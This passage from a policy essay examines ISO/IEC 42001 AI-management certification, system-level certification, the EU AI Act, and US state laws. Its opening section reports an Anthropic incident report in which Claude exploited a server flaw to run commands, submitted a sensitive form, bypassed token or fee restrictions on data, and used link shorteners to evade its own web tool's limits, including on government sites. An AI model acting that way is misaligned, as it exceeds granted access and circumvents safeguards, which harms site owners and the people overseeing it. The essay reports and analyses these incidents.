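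Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes things Claude did on real websites and servers that it should not have done. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", and that it had notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

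The incidents alone don't show that Anthropic's management system failed or that Schellman was wrong to certify it. They happened during evaluations and internal use, which may or may not fall within the certificate's scope. More importantly, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to find problems and deal with their causes, not to prevent every problem. Anthropic found the incidents, grouped them, told the people affected and removed the access that had made the incidents possible.

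The report doesn't show that the system worked well, either. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic had assessed the risk of giving a model live web access during tests, how long the actions went unnoticed, and who could have stopped them. She would also ask about the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic reported in July and September, which it considers significantly more severe. If the earlier incidents had the same cause as the October cases, and some of the October cases happened after Anthropic thought it had dealt with that cause, that would be evidence of a real weakness. If Anthropic found the October cases because the earlier incidents prompted it to look for more, the search would count in its favor.

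Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors are expected to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system responsible. Schellman could do that at a surveillance audit, but the public may not see the result, because audit reports are confidential unless the client releases them.

The case does show that certification does not guarantee how a model will behave. Someone who wanted to know whether Claude would respect a website's restrictions would have learned far more from the October report than from the certificate.

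### Certifying a single AI system

The employer in the example mainly wants to know whether Larkfield's software will treat its applicants fairly. System-level certification, the kind Shankar worked on, is meant to answer questions like that.

In June 2022, three months after Shankar took charge of policy and delivery at the Responsible AI Institute, the Institute published its plans for a certification programme. *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022) describes the demand for the programme, its scope and how the Institute would deliver it, with a financial institution as a case study. The title page names the Institute but no individual authors, so the plans can't be credited to Shankar personally. The Institute's companion document, *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022), is a preliminary draft of the requirements. It explains the scoring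 and has sections on system operation and explainability.

According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches*, each certificate would cover one specific use of AI. A certificate for Larkfield's CV-screening software might cover one employer's use of it to fill warehouse jobs. An assessor could ask whether the scores predict anything relevant to warehouse work and whether recruiters understand them. Larkfield's management system certificate doesn't establish either. The answers might be different for an employer that used the same software to hire nurses.

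In September 2023, Shankar told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the Institute's certification programme and a paper on AI certification by the Certification Working Group (Shankar, *Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2023). The Institute had set up this group with the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and the World Economic Forum. The finished paper, *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024), came out the following April. It presents the outcome of discussions among all its contributors, so its arguments aren't necessarily Shankar's.

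The group wrote that people often mistake management system certification for product certification, which has its own rules in another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. It wanted to combine the two in a "joint certification". For Larkfield, a joint certificate might say that a given version of the software passed certain tests for a certain use, and that the company has a reliable process for repeating the tests when the software changes. This would cover both gaps, but the group also listed serious obstacles:

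- **Changing systems.** Developers update AI systems gradually, and may be unable to reproduce an earlier version. Performance can also decline as the data changes. A product certificate could be out of date within months.
- **Uncertain outputs.** Many systems give probabilities instead of fixed results, which makes it hard to say definitively that they meet a requirement.
- **Ready-made components.** Larkfield bought its language model from a supplier that didn't build it for hiring. An assessor may not be able to find out how the supplier trained it, and no agreed model of the AI supply chain tells her which company has to answer for what.
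- **No agreed objectives.** Standards for managing AI don't settle whether the aim is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group thought that governments should decide this, since standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy.

Until research solves the technical problems, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report recommends using process analysis, impact assessments, risk treatment and continued surveillance. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires largely the same things. In the short term, then, the group's product certification would depend heavily on the same methods as management system certification and would share some of their weaknesses. Several contributors also worked for firms that sold products or services in this market. The report calls third-party warranties for AI systems "a powerful complement to certifications", and it names Armilla, where the contributor Phil Dawson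 worked, as one provider.

The group wanted standardized impact assessments and a fuller set of documents to support certification. ISO and IEC have since published two standards that address these requests, ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 42006. The group also proposed a joint certification, which doesn't seem to have been developed further.

In 2022 the Institute made an early start on its own programme with a pilot, run with Canada's accreditation body and announced in *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot with Standards Council of Canada*. The pilot doesn't appear to have produced a publicly available accredited certificate. The Institute was still active in December 2025, and its website describes a project to validate a generative AI system for one of Britain's four biggest banks. That project assesses a single system, much as the Institute planned in 2022, but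 validation by the Institute isn't accredited certification. If the employer wants evidence about the CV-screening software itself, it will probably have to commission its own test or agree with Larkfield on a tester they both trust.

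## Deciding how far law and purchasing should rely on certification

An employer that wants better evidence about Larkfield's software can ask more questions or pay for a test, but a government has to write one rule for thousands of suppliers, most of which it will never examine. It could require ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, accept them as one kind of evidence, or let buyers and suppliers decide whether to use them.

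Shankar has argued since 2022 that governments should use certification. In the World Economic Forum's *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer* (2022), Shankar and Ashley Casovan argue that any regulatory approach should include the certification of individual AI systems, partly because AI changes faster than lawmakers can respond. They say that experts should develop the certification programmes, independent third parties should deliver them, and there should be a trail that others can audit. An organization could then "prove" to regulators that its system complies with the applicable rules.

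An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't establish legal compliance, because the auditors don't assess it. Even a certificate for an individual AI system would establish compliance only if the regulator had agreed to accept it.

Shankar and Dawson make a more careful case in their January 2024 article, arguing mainly that policymakers should see standards and certification as "mechanisms that support legislation and regulatory objectives", not as alternatives to legislation. The democratic process determines what the law should protect. Standards then turn principles such as explainability into specific requirements, and certification programmes check claims about particular systems. Legislators can borrow definitions, benchmarks and certification marks from both. Shankar and Dawson also want governments to fund research into testing methods, especially for the most advanced systems, because certification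 programmes depend on those methods.

They don't apply this argument to ISO/IEC 42001. But the European Union and several US states have since had to decide what role, if any, the standard should have in their laws.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. According to its European foreword, standards bodies in 34 countries had to make it a national standard by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A buyer in Spain and a supplier in Germany can now cite the same document, but adoption didn't give the standard any special status under the AI Act.

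For that, a standard has to be "harmonised". As the European Ombudsman explains, the European Commission first asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organizations to write the standard. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

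The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A week later, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, still listed no other harmonised standard.

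| | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | International text of 2023, unchanged | European text, written at the Commission's request |
| Intended users | Organizations that provide or use AI | Organizations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | Managing AI in general | Meeting the AI Act's quality management requirements |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for those requirements |

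Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, writes that the two standards overlap but "are not interchangeable". One likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and decide how much risk is acceptable, while the AI Act imposes duties on a provider whatever its objectives.

If Larkfield sells its CV-screening software in the EU, it will probably have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover software for selecting job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and delayed them. The rules for hiring software and other uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, under Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028.

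Larkfield can reuse much of its existing work, such as its document controls, internal audits and corrective action process. But it should compare that work with EN 18286 line by line, because its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption of conformity. Even if it follows EN 18286 in full, the presumption covers only quality management. Until more harmonised standards are available, it will have to show by other means that its data, human oversight and accuracy meet the Act's requirements.

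Developers of general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, have even less to rely on. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but the European Parliament's briefing notes that following the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

### Kentucky's law on AI in state government

Kentucky relies on ISO/IEC 42001 more directly. The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*, in force since March 2025, sets up a committee to govern how state agencies use AI. The committee's policy standards must "adhere to the latest version of Standard ISO/IEC 42001". An agency also needs a risk management policy before it uses a high-risk AI system to make a consequential decision. That policy must at least adhere to ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, so an agency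 could choose the NIST AI RMF instead.

The law doesn't require anyone to hold a certificate. If a Kentucky agency bought Larkfield's software to screen applicants for state jobs, the agency would need the risk policy, but Larkfield could sell to it without a certificate.

The law also gives people protections that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't. When an AI system makes decisions about citizens, the agency must disclose how it uses the system and how far humans check the results, and it must offer a way to appeal consequential decisions. Shankar and Dawson recommend a similar approach, in which the legislature decides what people are entitled to and uses the standard for the management process.

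Kentucky's law refers to the "latest version" of the standard, which is convenient because the state won't have to amend the law whenever ISO revises the standard. But this also lets an international committee change what Kentucky's policies must contain without a vote in Kentucky. Residents generally have to buy the standard to read it.

The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires less. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must have a risk policy that "considers" the NIST framework, "ISO/IEC 4200" (apparently a misprint for 42001) or another recognized framework.

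### Do voluntary schemes distract from legislation?

Shankar and Dawson address four objections that critics make on democratic grounds. The first is that voluntary standards distract policymakers from passing robust laws. Shankar and Dawson reply that policymakers should use standards to support laws. Doing so would avoid the problem, but their recommendation isn't evidence that policymakers will follow it.

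Europe did pass a law, so standards didn't distract it as the critics feared. But the law then had to wait for the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The Digital Omnibus gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for protections that Parliament had already approved. Shankar and Dawson noted with approval that the proposed Act "relies heavily" on standards, but didn't discuss what would happen if the standards were late.

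Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to run risk management programmes aligned with the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Concerning the use of automated decision-making technology in consequential decisions*. LawFuel reports that the new law still covers technology that materially influences hiring decisions but drops the requirement for a risk management programme. Companies can still keep their programmes and certificates, but people affected by a company without a programme can no longer point to a legal duty to have one.

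Bologa says governments are struggling to come up with viable alternatives to private certification. She quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a certified AI video company, who says that rigid regimes like the AI Act can't keep pace with the technology and that standards gave the company structure. That is a good reason for Synthesia to adopt a standard while the law is unsettled, but it does little to justify legislators leaving it that way, since Synthesia's less careful competitors can ignore the standard.

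### Do large companies dominate the drafting?

Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and multinational companies can afford to send people. Shankar and Dawson accept this and recommend that governments fund small businesses, indigenous groups, researchers and activists to take part, pay for pilots, and publish guidance for smaller organizations. They don't give an example of a government that had funded such groups to work on AI standards.

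Some evidence suggests that other groups can take part in writing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning" and pressed for clear requirements that protect consumers. It would be more useful to know which of ANEC's proposals made it into the final text and which companies opposed them.

Outsiders may find it hard to learn who writes AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public has a strong claim to know who wrote a standard that can determine who counts as complying with a law, though her request doesn't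 prove that large companies control the drafting.

The best reply to her is that the Commission, a public body, reviews every harmonised standard before it has legal effect. This review is a safeguard against a standard that falls short of the law, but it comes only after the drafters have made most of their choices. The Commission hasn't reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. A state that writes the standard into its own law, as Kentucky did, should review it in a similar way.

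### Does fragmentation burden small organizations?

Shankar and Dawson also agree with the third objection. They write that organizations in the US, the EU and China default to different standards, and that small organizations struggle to keep up with them all, let alone implement them. One of their two remedies is software that makes standards easier to apply, and they name Armilla and other members of the Responsible AI Institute as sources. They worked for those two organizations, and they give no figures on whether the software saves small firms money.

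Their other remedy is for governments to say in official guidelines and procurement documents which standards they consider important. This would help a small firm that sells to only one government, but would help a firm that sells to several only if they choose the same standards. So far they haven't. Kentucky names ISO/IEC 42001, while the Commission has cited EN 18286. Bologa expects companies to adopt both, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

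The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that market-driven standards can reduce duplication. They probably can within a market, where customers may settle on one certificate and stop sending their own questionnaires. But customers can't release Larkfield from the AI Act, so following a popular international standard may add to the work the Act already requires. A published comparison showing exactly which records satisfy both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 would help small firms more than another endorsement of either standard.

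### Does China's influence rule out democratic values?

The fourth objection rests on reports that the Chinese government places sympathetic people in key standards posts, funds delegates from companies such as Huawei, and sometimes has Chinese organizations vote as a bloc. Shankar and Dawson don't dispute the reports, but reply that international standard-setting has always been political, and that overreacting could split the global AI economy and drive away engineers who still cooperate across borders. They argue that democracies, including emerging ones such as India, should take a larger part, watch what China does, and work with it where both sides benefit.

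This policy is reasonable, but it carries a risk that they don't consider. Brookings (2024) warns that government engagement can undermine the bottom-up, research-driven character that makes the standards system effective. Paying for a university researcher to attend meetings probably adds little of this risk, but instructing delegates how to vote, as democracies accuse China of doing, adds much more.

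The evidence on results is mixed. In a 2025 university thesis on AI standards bodies, Tripathi finds that democratic coalitions have put language on fundamental rights into most new standards, but that authoritarian-leaning proposals persist.

The worry about Chinese influence seems overstated for ISO/IEC 42001. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged, so they evidently found nothing they had to remove. But the standard also does little to promote democratic values. A firm that sells surveillance software to an authoritarian government could conceivably assess the effects on society, decide that the risks are acceptable, and pass an audit. Democracies that want to forbid such a product will have to do it by law.

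### Requiring a certificate from suppliers

Shankar and Dawson want governments to write standards into procurement documents, but they don't say whether suppliers should have to hold a certificate. A strict requirement would be easy to check, but it would exclude small suppliers that can't pay for an audit and bring in companies that want the certificate but care little about the management system.

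Open MIC (2022), a nonprofit that works with investors in technology and media companies, warned that growing demand for AI certification would attract firms willing to "rubber stamp" poor practices for profit. The Responsible AI Institute's summary of the Certification Working Group's report calls for clear rules on the use of conformity assessment so that nobody can manipulate it.

Accreditation is the best answer to Open MIC, and ISO/IEC 42006 has added many of the accreditation rules for AI that were missing when Open MIC wrote. But the supplier still chooses and pays the certification body. If a government makes certificates compulsory, suppliers will have more reason to look for the most lenient accredited auditor, and accreditation bodies will have more auditors to oversee.

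A state agency buying hiring software could accept an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of how the supplier manages AI, if the certificate's scope includes the product. It could let a small supplier without a certificate submit its impact assessment, risk register and latest internal audit instead. The agency could not learn from either whether the software scores its applicants fairly, so the contract should also require a bias test on applications like the agency's own, and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.
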